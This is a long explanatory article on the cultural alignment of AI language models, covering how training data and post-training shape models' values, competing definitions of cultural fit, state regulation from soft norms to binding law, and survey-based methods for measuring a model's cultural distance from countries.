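# Cultural alignment of AI systems: what it means and where it stands between soft norms and binding law

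## Background: how AI models acquire values and how states make rules for them

Cultural alignment is the attempt to fit the language, knowledge and judgments of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to a particular people's language, norms and values. It mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which respond to text with text. People ask these chatbots about schoolwork and tax, but also about marriage and quarrels with their parents, where good advice may differ between Lagos and Berlin. Governments have started to take an interest, and some have written rules about it.

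Value alignment, the broader idea behind cultural alignment, means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human values or intentions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that no single set of values holds for all individuals or cultures, and that even members of one community may disagree. Someone therefore has to choose the values, and Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, separate this normative work from the technical work of getting a system to follow those values. They place national and cultural values on a middle level, below universal ethical principles and above the rules of a single organisation. Researchers define cultural alignment in competing ways, but they all need to explain how a model acquires anything like values.

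### How developers make a language model

Developers first collect text, most of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and sources. In pre-training, software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. The error is usually measured as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result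 is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering a question.

Post-training supplies that and shapes what the model refuses to do. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training program rewards the kind they prefer. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with filters, web access and a chat window, and releases it.

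### Where the values come in

Pre-training fits a model to the frequencies in its training text, without any list of values. The error measure is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so if a certain phrase is followed by "color" three times out of four and by "colour" the rest of the time, a well-trained model will give "color" a probability of about 0.75. In the same way, the model gives higher probability to statements about divorce, or about how to address one's boss, that appear more often in the text. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, conclude that such systems cannot be neutral because training data encode particular worldviews.

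English is the most common language on the web, but estimates of its share differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6 percent each. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and estimates about 20 percent for English and 19 percent for Chinese. English has a larger share in the training sets with published figures, at roughly 93 percent of the data for GPT-3 and 90 percent for Llama 2, though both models are now old. Many developers use the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, which launched a project in December 2024 to correct the overrepresentation of English with the help of people who speak other languages.

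The people who rate a model's answers apply their own standards. Norms about hate speech, violence and sex differ by culture, region and language, and Solaiman and colleagues see no common standard for what counts as sensitive. Whether a model tells a grown daughter to obey her father, for example, depends partly on whether raters marked such answers up or down. Outsiders can seldom check who did the rating, because most companies disclose little about how they build their most advanced models.

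Developers also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, which the company uses as a target for training and a standard for testing. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the reply marked as a violation opens with ethical questions about the trade. A health ministry might well prefer the second reply, and more computing power would not show the ministry to be wrong. OpenAI concedes that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. Anyone at the company may propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and the public can send comments, but OpenAI gives the final approval. The company continues to revise the text, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August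 2026.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a comparable document that it calls a constitution and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible answers, and the company can then train later models on the results. Human raters are therefore no longer the only judges in post-training, and where a model ranks the answers, the document and the people who wrote it have more influence.

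### American English as the default

Spelling gives an unusually clean view of the balance between British and American English in training data, because the two express the same content in slightly different forms. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs such as colour/color and tracked them through model development. In six large collections of pre-training text, American spellings accounted for 73 to 87 percent of occurrences. In 21 public post-training datasets, the American share of spellings and words together was 76 percent, rising to 87 percent in one group of data about safe and unsafe answers.

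The models show the same bias toward American English. Nayeem and Rafiei took pairs of sentences that differed only in using the British or American form, kept the pairs with equal numbers of tokens, and computed the prediction error for each version. All ten models they tested this way had a higher average error on the British version. The gap was wider after post-training in each of five model families, but they decline to call post-training the cause without a controlled experiment.

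They then asked ten chat models general-knowledge questions in plain English and classified the answers with a scoring method that had been right on 93 percent of test passages. Between 66 and 79 percent of the answers were classified as American. Asking for British English reduced that share, but unevenly. On the more encyclopaedic questions, GPT-4o's share of American answers fell from 79 to 45 percent, while that of StableLM 2, a small model from a British developer, fell only from 74 to 70 percent. The tested models date from about 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond better to such a request.

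A model's country of origin made little difference to its default. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3 from China, Mistral Small from France and Falcon 3 from the United Arab Emirates all gave American answers about three times in four. Nayeem and Rafiei do not attribute this to national causes, but shared materials probably explain part of it. The Emirati institute behind Falcon built a text collection from Common Crawl, and 77 percent of the spellings in it are American. The tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) of the British model StableLM splits every test word exactly as GPT-4's does.

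American spellings such as "color" do little harm, but the American pattern extends to models' knowledge. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as the number for the emergency services. It reports that American answers made up 50 percent of the models' output, against 26 percent in the reference data. The excess varied widely and was close to zero for Falcon 3, so a model can write American English without assuming that its user lives in America.

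The advice AI models give also shows a cultural tilt, though the evidence is thinner. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and an ageing parent's claims on an eldest child, and compared their advice with survey answers from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first), the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers overall, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice more group-minded than its survey answers. The study had a single researcher and used two other AI models to score the advice. Their scores agreed only moderately, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

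### Does a model take after its makers?

All this explains why models lean towards English and America. It is harder to settle whether a model also takes on the outlook of its developer's own country. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) offers the best-known evidence that it does. The study had a range of models describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, and compared the moral judgements in the descriptions. It found differences between models from different regions, and also between one model's answers in different languages, and concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect the worldview of its creators.

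General questionnaires about values give different results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models tended to land near Western populations, whether they came from the United States, Europe or China. The questionnaire gave no usable position for a model post-trained to represent Arabic-speaking culture. Three models from the Chinese Qwen family, trained heavily on Chinese text, scored strongly towards self-expression, a trait such surveys associate with rich Western countries. The paper suggests that the questionnaire, which had ten questions in English, is a more likely cause of these results than the training data.

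The two findings can both be true. Developers train on much of the same raw text but do their post-training separately, and a company decides during post-training what its model may say about a head of state. This suggests that models would show a much stronger home bias on contested political figures than on everyday attitudes. That is a conjecture, and the questionnaire results are too unreliable to confirm it.

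### What states ask for

This raises two questions. What does it mean for a model to fit a culture when its spelling, knowledge, advice and politics can each match a different one? And how far do states require models to fit a culture?

States come to the second question through AI sovereignty, the capacity of a state or people to decide for itself how AI is built, used and governed on its territory. Of 36 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, 35 now use AI in at least one area of government. Nayeem and Rafiei observe that national strategies increasingly stress control over computing power, data and models. If a foreign company writes the document that sets out how a model should behave, a government may want a say in it.

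A state can try to shape an AI model's values through a soft norm or a binding law. A soft norm is a written standard of conduct that carries no legal duty, such as a guideline, charter or strategy. A binding law creates a legal duty that an authority can enforce. Some rules fall between the two, such as those that nobody has to meet but on which public money or contracts depend. In the neighbouring field of AI safety, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few regimes beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

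Raymond Sun, who runs an online map of AI regulation around the world and writes as techieray, applied this contrast to culture in *My 4 predictions for AI regulatory culture in 2026*. Sun predicted that cultural alignment would become the "soft new frontier of AI sovereignty", and saw a spectrum emerging outside the English-speaking markets from "soft ethical guidelines to hard-coded legal requirements". The softer measures include the African Union's 2024 continental strategy, which calls for data that include indigenous languages; the UAE's AI charter of the same year; and the ethics principles that the Saudi data and AI authority issued in 2023. A Brazilian bill whose principles include plurality and the protection of cultural rights is further along the spectrum. The most binding example is Vietnam's law on the digital technology industry, which, on Sun's reading, bans AI systems that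 harm the country's cultural traditions.

Sun expected companies to move from being "compliant" to being "compliant and localised", and thought governments might use cultural alignment as a quiet form of protectionism. Foreign developers who could not reflect local language, history or values might then face limits on deployment, certification or sales to government. Sun also called this the trickiest of the four predictions to write, because there was no specific practical effect to point to.

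This is a commentator's observation and should be weighed as such. Sun had Google's Gemini model generate predictions from the regulation map, then wrote the article by hand, using the AI draft as a reference and further AI tools to restyle the text and check statements. The legal examples therefore need checking against the original legal texts. One of them, a Brazilian bill, was not yet law when Sun wrote, because it had passed the Senate but not the lower house. Sun also deliberately left the United States, China and the European Union out of the spectrum, so it omits any rules they have about what an AI system may say.

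The idea of a single spectrum is also difficult because how strongly a rule binds is separate from how much cultural fit it demands. A ban on AI that harms tradition may bind every company in the country and still leave engineers not knowing how the model's answers should change. A strategy without legal force can ask for something as specific as training data in indigenous languages.

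## What cultural alignment means

An engineer who has to make a model respect Vietnamese tradition needs to know what would count as success. Researchers have proposed at least three definitions of cultural alignment, and each requires different evidence. Most studies in the field don't define the term and rely on whatever their test data contain.

### Mirroring a group of users

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines cultural alignment as fitting an AI system to the "shared beliefs, values, and norms" of the people who use it. Later papers still cite this definition. Its idea of culture comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

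Although their definition concerns users, they tested alignment by country. They put 24 questions from Hofstede's survey to several models and checked whether the answers ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the same order as the human results. When they didn't tell a model which nationality to adopt, they assigned one based on the language of the question, so a model answering in English counted as American. But a system's users may differ considerably from the rest of their country. A homework chatbot in Lagos, for example, has mostly young users, whose shared norms are unlikely to match those of the average Nigerian adult.

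*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) quotes a later version, in which developers tailor a system to "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms of specific user groups". This version adds the purpose of improving people's dealings with AI and preventing cultural misunderstandings. That purpose doesn't really require mirroring a group's beliefs, since an interpreter can prevent misunderstandings by knowing what both sides believe without sharing the beliefs of either. The paper also cites a broader definition that includes knowledge, art, law and custom. Under that definition, a model could fail by lacking information about a festival as well as by giving marriage advice that is foreign to the user's culture.

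### Alignment as a two-way process

In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) object that this approach is one-directional, because developers take values from a survey and build them into a model. They propose a "bidirectional" process in which developers would find out which values matter to people for the particular system, then align it through forms of interaction that its users help to shape.

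Part of their argument is that people want different things from different systems. A general survey of values would miss patterns that earlier studies found, such as unexpected trust in medical AI among some marginalised communities and sharp national differences over military AI.

In a small experiment, Bravansky and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-choice survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model sometimes gave a bare choice, sometimes reasoned first, and sometimes wrote something longer, such as a blog post or a reply to a radio host. For China, its similarity to the human answers was 0.60 with bare choices, 0.68 with reasoning and 0.65 in the longer pieces. The other countries showed the same pattern, but the differences are modest and the margins of error overlap. The model took no identifiable side in 29 to 40 percent of the longer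 pieces, compared with less than 2 percent of the bare choices, so a model that takes a side on a questionnaire may not take one in a blog post. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one task.

Orlowski and colleagues go further and conclude that cultural alignment can only be a property of a single interaction, not of a model. They say the model needs an internal picture of a specific cultural context and the ability to express layers of meaning, and its response must be based on what the user's own words imply. They call such responses "thick", after the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same eyelid movement with different meanings. Johnson (2026) supports the two-way view on different grounds in a philosophy doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*. Johnson argues that models, people and institutions continually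 shape values together, and that a benchmark helps to create the thing it measures.

If this is right, people could certify a particular use of a model as culturally aligned, but not the model itself. A weakness of the two-way definition is that a system can hardly fail it. If users help set the standard while they use the system, a developer needs another basis for saying that an answer got the culture wrong.

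### Whose values, in which situations, from what evidence

The most recent definition returns to a standard that exists before anyone uses the system, but specifies it much more closely. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural value alignment as a model's ability to respond, across many culturally sensitive situations, in line with "the distribution of value-grounded judgments within a target cultural community". Because the standard is a distribution, it includes the community's disagreements, and a belief no longer has to be shared by the whole community to count.

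A developer then has to decide whose values to represent, where to observe them and what to accept as evidence of them. To study these choices, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in general questionnaires, chose realistic situations that they thought revealed something about their culture, and said which values should come first in each. The questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. People also reached similar answers for different reasons. Two people may both say that a son should take in his widowed mother, one from duty and the other because a care home costs too much. A model that learned only their answer would wrongly predict that both would still give it if care homes became cheap.

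AI models first filtered the candidate situations, partly for questions on which cultures seemed likely to differ. Participants then worked only on those they rated highly for distinctiveness, importance and realism. This makes the data informative about differences, but views that Koreans and Japanese share are less likely to appear in the description of either culture.

All these researchers take the culture of a particular group, the reference group, as the standard for value alignment. They disagree about whether the standard exists before people use the system and whether it is one shared view or a spread of views.

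### The trouble with proxies

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. In practice, each paper's dataset defined culture through stand-ins, which the researchers call proxies. Demographic proxies, such as region, language or religion, identify the people being studied, while semantic proxies, such as food, kinship terms or values, identify the subject matter. Most studies used region, language or both. The choice of proxies also follows Western debates about diversity, so caste seldom appears, although it matters a great deal in India.

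*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations that 57 papers reported about their own work. It found that 36 percent of the papers used nationality as a proxy for culture, and that 28 percent acknowledged their proxy was too coarse to capture differences within a group. Another 12 percent acknowledged that their data was static while culture changes.

Their deeper objection is to the "facts" about cultures that researchers extract from online discussion. A person from the American Midwest who asks for a "pop" instead of a "soda" reveals something about where they grew up, but someone who writes online that Midwesterners say "pop" reveals a belief about Midwesterners, which may be outdated or come from an outsider. Software that gathers such remarks therefore collects stereotypes, and only incidentally information about the culture described. It also misses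 what a community takes too much for granted to discuss.

In *Taming Cultural Fractals*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh also criticize vague proxies such as nationality and ethnicity. They argue that when developers supply data without specifying a target, an uneven sample determines how the model represents the culture. They recommend much narrower targets, such as Indonesian business culture or Vietnamese family dynamics.

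Proxies are still useful. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider them sensible because nobody can measure culture directly, and ask only that researchers say which facet they are measuring. How good a proxy is depends on the question. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) treats countries as cultures, but its main questions concern prices and units of measurement, where an American expects 104 °F and a French user 40 °C. Nationality predicts which units people use very well, and much better than it predicts what they think they owe their parents.

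### The group, the layer and the kind of match

A claim that a model "fits Korean culture" leaves three things unspecified. The first is the reference group, which could be the nation, Korean speakers anywhere, or Korean Buddhists. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, profession, class and region, and that which one is most prominent depends on the situation.

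The claim also leaves open which layer of the culture the model should match. Suppose a user in Seoul has just lost their father. The model needs enough command of the language to use the right level of politeness in Korean, and it needs to know what happens at a Korean funeral. It also needs to understand etiquette if the user asks how to thank the guests, moral values if they ask whether the eldest son should bear the cost, and the law if they ask what shares the widow and children inherit. A model can do well on one of these layers and badly on another.

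Language is the layer that misleads people most, because they can see it. A user normally sees one fluent answer and cannot tell whether it is right. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions sourced in their original languages, found that models often lack cultural knowledge and still report high confidence in wrong answers. Asking again sometimes produces the right answer, but only by chance, and letting the model look things up does not help consistently with obscure facts.

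Finally, knowing a norm, respecting it and endorsing it are different things. *Nunchi-Bench* (Kim and Lee, 2025) separates knowledge from respect with questions about 31 Korean superstitions, such as the belief that writing a person's name in red brings death. A model shows knowledge by picking this meaning from a list. In another question, a user wants to ice a friend's name in red on a birthday cake because red is the friend's favourite colour. The model shows respect by mentioning how a Korean might take it. Neither answer requires the model to endorse the belief by treating red ink as dangerous.

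The twelve models that Kim and Lee tested often had the relevant cultural knowledge but failed to use it. Most had learned that Koreans traditionally regard an apple eaten in the evening as poison, yet none applied this when a user planned to serve apples to Korean relatives at night. Mentioning Korea explicitly helped a great deal. On the English advice questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 16 points without the mention and 93 with it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports a similar gap in 2026, where models work out a user's background but don't use it.

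### Localization, personalization and legal compliance

Localization means adapting an existing model or product to a country's language, law and customs. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman think that much of what researchers call cultural work is better understood as localization, such as getting an image generator to draw the local currency or stopping a shopping assistant from buying food that breaks a religious rule. They prefer this narrower goal because it makes developers name an application and an audience. They suggest that differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality for a healthcare chatbot. Localization can also leave a model's moral judgments unchanged. A chatbot fully localized for Japan, including its forms and tax law, might still tell an unhappy employee to confront the boss as a Californian would.

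Personalization takes the individual as the standard. Yao and colleagues argue that it cannot replace cultural alignment because it requires a lot of data about each user, and because an individual's preferences do not settle what is appropriate when other people are involved. Somebody writing a wedding speech has their own taste in jokes but also needs to know what the guests will expect. Yao and colleagues therefore place cultural communities between universal alignment, which applies one standard to everyone, and personalization.

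Legal compliance overlaps with cultural alignment because law is part of culture. Kasprowicz (2025), in *Alignment Problem as Cultural and Legal Challenge*, calls law a cultural technology and argues that shared habits of interpretation explain why one country welcomes AI rules as a protection of rights while another rejects the same rules as an obstacle to growth. A model can comply with the law and still offend people, because most rude behavior is legal. Law and custom can also conflict. India banned dowry in 1961, but many families still pay it, so a model that helps a family negotiate a dowry is following custom while helping the family break the law.

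### Pluralistic alignment and its three forms

Pluralistic alignment means designing a system to serve people with different values instead of one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. To compare them, suppose a user asks whether an eldest son must take in his ageing parents, and that 70 percent of the population would say yes and 30 percent no.

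An *Overton-pluralistic* model would present both views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Formally, the model's response to a question *x* has to cover all of *W*(*x*), the set of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may impose further limits, for instance for safety. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) directly trains a single small model for Overton pluralism, whereas an earlier system had to combine a general model with several community-specific ones.

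A *steerable* model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. Its answer has to follow faithfully from that perspective, so a model told to answer as a Confucian should answer in line with Confucian thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment (steering towards a group) and personalization (steering towards an individual) as steerable pluralism. Steering can produce stereotypes, especially when the specified perspective is as broad as "Asian".

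A *distributionally pluralistic* model would say yes in about 70 percent of conversations and no in the rest. For a reference population *G*, the condition is that

P(model answers *y* | *x*) = P(a member of *G* answers *y* | *x*)

for every answer *y*. This is useful for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey before sending it to real people. It suits advice badly, because each user would receive one answer, more or less by lottery, and might never learn that others disagree.

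Distributional pluralism has attracted the most criticism. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that developers have no clear way to choose the population, and that existing opinions change over time and partly reflect inequality and exclusion. Models are also bad at reproducing disagreement. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared ten models with people from ten countries and found that the models tended to exaggerate agreement, even on subjects where they recognised a real consensus, such as corruption. On science and technology, the models confidently agreed on views on which people had no consensus.

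In these terms, Masoud and colleagues want a model that can be steered to a group's shared view, while Yao and colleagues want one that can be steered to a community and reproduce the spread of judgments within it. Neither goal makes a system pluralistic in the wider sense. A developer who aligned a model with a single official culture would achieve a form of cultural alignment but might serve the country's other communities worse than before.

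### Four difficult cases

Igbo is a minority language in Nigeria. If the reference group is the nation, a model could satisfy the first definition by giving an Igbo speaker the average Nigerian's opinions in good Igbo. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) warns against confusing fluency with cultural fidelity in this way, and its benchmark scores the two separately.

The choice of language can also change a model's values in ways nobody intended. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same 144 scenarios in eight languages. In each scenario a government restricts a human right, and scores run from 1 (the model strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (it strongly endorses it). GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for a Claude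 model to 4.30 for a Qwen model. Samway and colleagues advise caution about the Zulu results because the translations are less reliable. They did not survey Zulu speakers, but the Claude and Qwen averages are too far apart for both to be close to what Zulu speakers think.

Yao and colleagues' definition works better here, because a developer can treat Igbo speakers as a community and sample widely among them. But the same user will sometimes want the national answer, because the right reference group depends on the layer. It is Nigeria for a question about income tax and the Igbo community for a question about greeting an elder.

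A nurse who grew up in Korea and has lived in Lyon for twenty years might ask an AI system how to tell her mother that she will not be home for the holidays. Yao and colleagues' data would give little help in answering her. They accepted participants only if indicators such as nationality, residence, main language, family background and self-described identity consistently pointed to one community. This is a sensible way to find people who know a culture well, but it excludes many of those who live between two.

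The nurse also cannot rely on her choice of language to convey what she wants. Jeripity Venkata's audit of advice on personal dilemmas compared prompts in the local language with prompts in English, and gave the user's country in both. Using the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points less individualist on a five-point scale and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. These shifts are small. Stating a country had a much larger effect, but the nurse would have two countries to state. The two-way definition works best here because it lets her say that her mother will judge the message by Korean standards and that she herself no longer does, though she has to explain this herself.

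Many Iranians know the superstition that people should not sweep the floor at night. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) tests models on such customs because people learn them from one another without empirical grounds. Taken literally, the first definition requires a model to mirror this belief even though it is false, because the group shares it. Sorensen and colleagues' wording has a similar problem. They intend the Overton window for questions without an established answer, but under their wording an answer can count as reasonable through popular support alone, and even as correct if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it.

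The distinction between knowing, respecting and endorsing resolves most of this. When a user plans to cook seaweed soup for a Korean roommate on the day of an exam, Kim and Lee's ideal reply explains that some Koreans avoid the soup before exams because seaweed is slippery. It doesn't claim that the soup causes failure, and the user can decide what to do.

Respect of this kind is easy when the belief is harmless. If most people in a region believed that a child with diarrhoea should drink less, a good model would need to recognise that belief as the reason a parent was withholding water, and then contradict it plainly. A model that matched the population's distribution of beliefs would give the dangerous advice most of the time.

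**A majority norm that denies a minority its rights.** Suppose that most people in a country think landlords may turn away tenants of a certain faith, and a landlord asks a chatbot to write the refusal. A model that mirrors the shared norm writes it. If the model instead reproduces the distribution of opinion, the minority's objection appears in proportion to its numbers, so the smallest minorities get the least protection. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that common opinions may be harmful and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but one of their methods for identifying these is a minimum level of popular support, which a small minority's view might not reach. The two-way definition is no safer, because the landlord is the user and the tenant is not in the conversation.

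Real surveys contain such norms, which can concern women as well as minorities. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) cite a World Values Survey question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand, 91 percent of respondents answered "never", compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. They also ran the survey on five older models and concluded that those less aligned with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries gave more answers that violate human rights.

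Their figures support that conclusion only weakly. BLOOM, the least Western of the five models, gave answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, which was among the most Western, matched the Chinese model Qwen at about 14 percent. Under the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, GPT-3.5 did worst, at 16.7 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for BLOOM and 13.7 percent for Qwen. AI models also did most of the judging. A less Western model is therefore not necessarily worse on rights, although the survey answers show that a model that reflects majority opinion sometimes would be.

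None of the definitions contains a reason to refuse the landlord, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, though it can come from within the region. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia find a shared commitment to dignity and equality in the Universal Declaration and in the Arab, African and South-East Asian charters, which governments of those regions adopted themselves. A developer who follows such a charter against majority opinion can still let the model explain how common the prejudice is and what the country's law says about it. The model would then describe the norm without respecting it, and would refuse to write the landlord's letter.

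## How cultural alignment is measured

To check whether a model fits a chosen reference group, most researchers give the model a questionnaire that pollsters have already given to people, then measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The method costs little to run and gives one number per country, so it appeals to people who want to rank models or write rules about them.

### Placing a model on a map of values

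The best-known version uses a map of world values devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map draws on the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and positions countries by their residents' answers to ten questions. These include how happy people feel, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, and whether they think homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

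Ten answers have to become two coordinates. Researchers first standardise each answer by subtracting the survey average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a question with a ten-point scale does not count for more than one with a four-point scale. They then run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the differences between people. Two of these sums, PC1 and PC2, become the axes after a fixed rescaling:

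x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, researchers put the same ten questions to it and ask for a bare number each time. They process its answers with the same averages, deviations and weights, as if the model were one more respondent. The cultural distance between the model and a country is then the length of the straight line between them:

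d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

In an invented example, a model is at (1, 1) and a country is at (−0.5, −1). The gaps are 1.5 and 2, so the distance is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5.

The two axes account for only 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, so a model can have the same coordinates as a country and still differ from it on several of the questions.

### From GPT-3 to open models

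Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), applied the method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared them with 107 countries and territories. They began each question by telling the model to answer as an average human being. They varied this instruction in ten ways, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI retired it before they could test the rest.

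Without a country in the prompt, all five models gave answers close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then tried what they call cultural prompting, which tells a model that it was born and lives in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and its distance from Jordan to 0.36, but it moved closer to only 71 percent of the countries. The prompt for Taiwan increased its distance from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94, and the prompt for Finland increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

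These models are now several generations old, but newer models show the same pattern. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All five clustered on the self-expression side of the map when the prompt named no country, and moved closer to the average country when it named one.

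Eren and colleagues also used software to search for a better prompt. One language model wrote instructions, and the software tried them on the model under test and kept the one with the smallest average distance to a set of training countries. They then measured the distance to countries outside that set. The table gives average distances, and its last column shows results for the optimisation method that did best overall.

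| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompts beat the hand-written one for four of the five models. They also carried over to countries the software had not seen, but the ten questions stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt that moves a model towards Jordan on these questions would do so on others. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance does not necessarily mean appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or long conversations.

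*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found another weakness of distance as a measure, using a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions. Whatever country the models were meant to represent, their answers clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the real survey values. A model would therefore score well on a country with middling values even if its answers reflected nothing specific to that country. The paper proposes a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

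### When the format changes the result

A person's values should not depend much on whether a questionnaire lists "very important" first or last. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this holds for five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries, and varied the order of the options and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

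This weakens any ranking based on a single format. Pollsters have long known that layout affects people's answers too, but Khan and colleagues did not measure how much those answers move under the same changes, which makes it harder to judge how serious the problem is.

They found similar instability in a task that doesn't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote 600 job application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. The ratings shifted with the length of the rating scale, the role the prompt assigned to the model, and above all whether the model had to explain its reasoning first. Not all of these prompt changes are trivial, since a career coach and the manager who has to work with the applicant might reasonably prefer different letters.

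Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. They sorted 65 countries into groups using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This held for both the human data and the models' answers, so the problem lies partly in culture itself. A country's attitude toward authority is a poor predictor of its attitude toward saving for the future, so a model that matches the country on the first may not match it on the second.

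Last, they tested steering by telling the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries and comparing the results with real people's answers. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. A survey from Brazil would have approximated Jordanian opinion better than a model told to answer as a Jordanian. Part of the gap probably arises because national averages lie close together, while a model picks one option per question.

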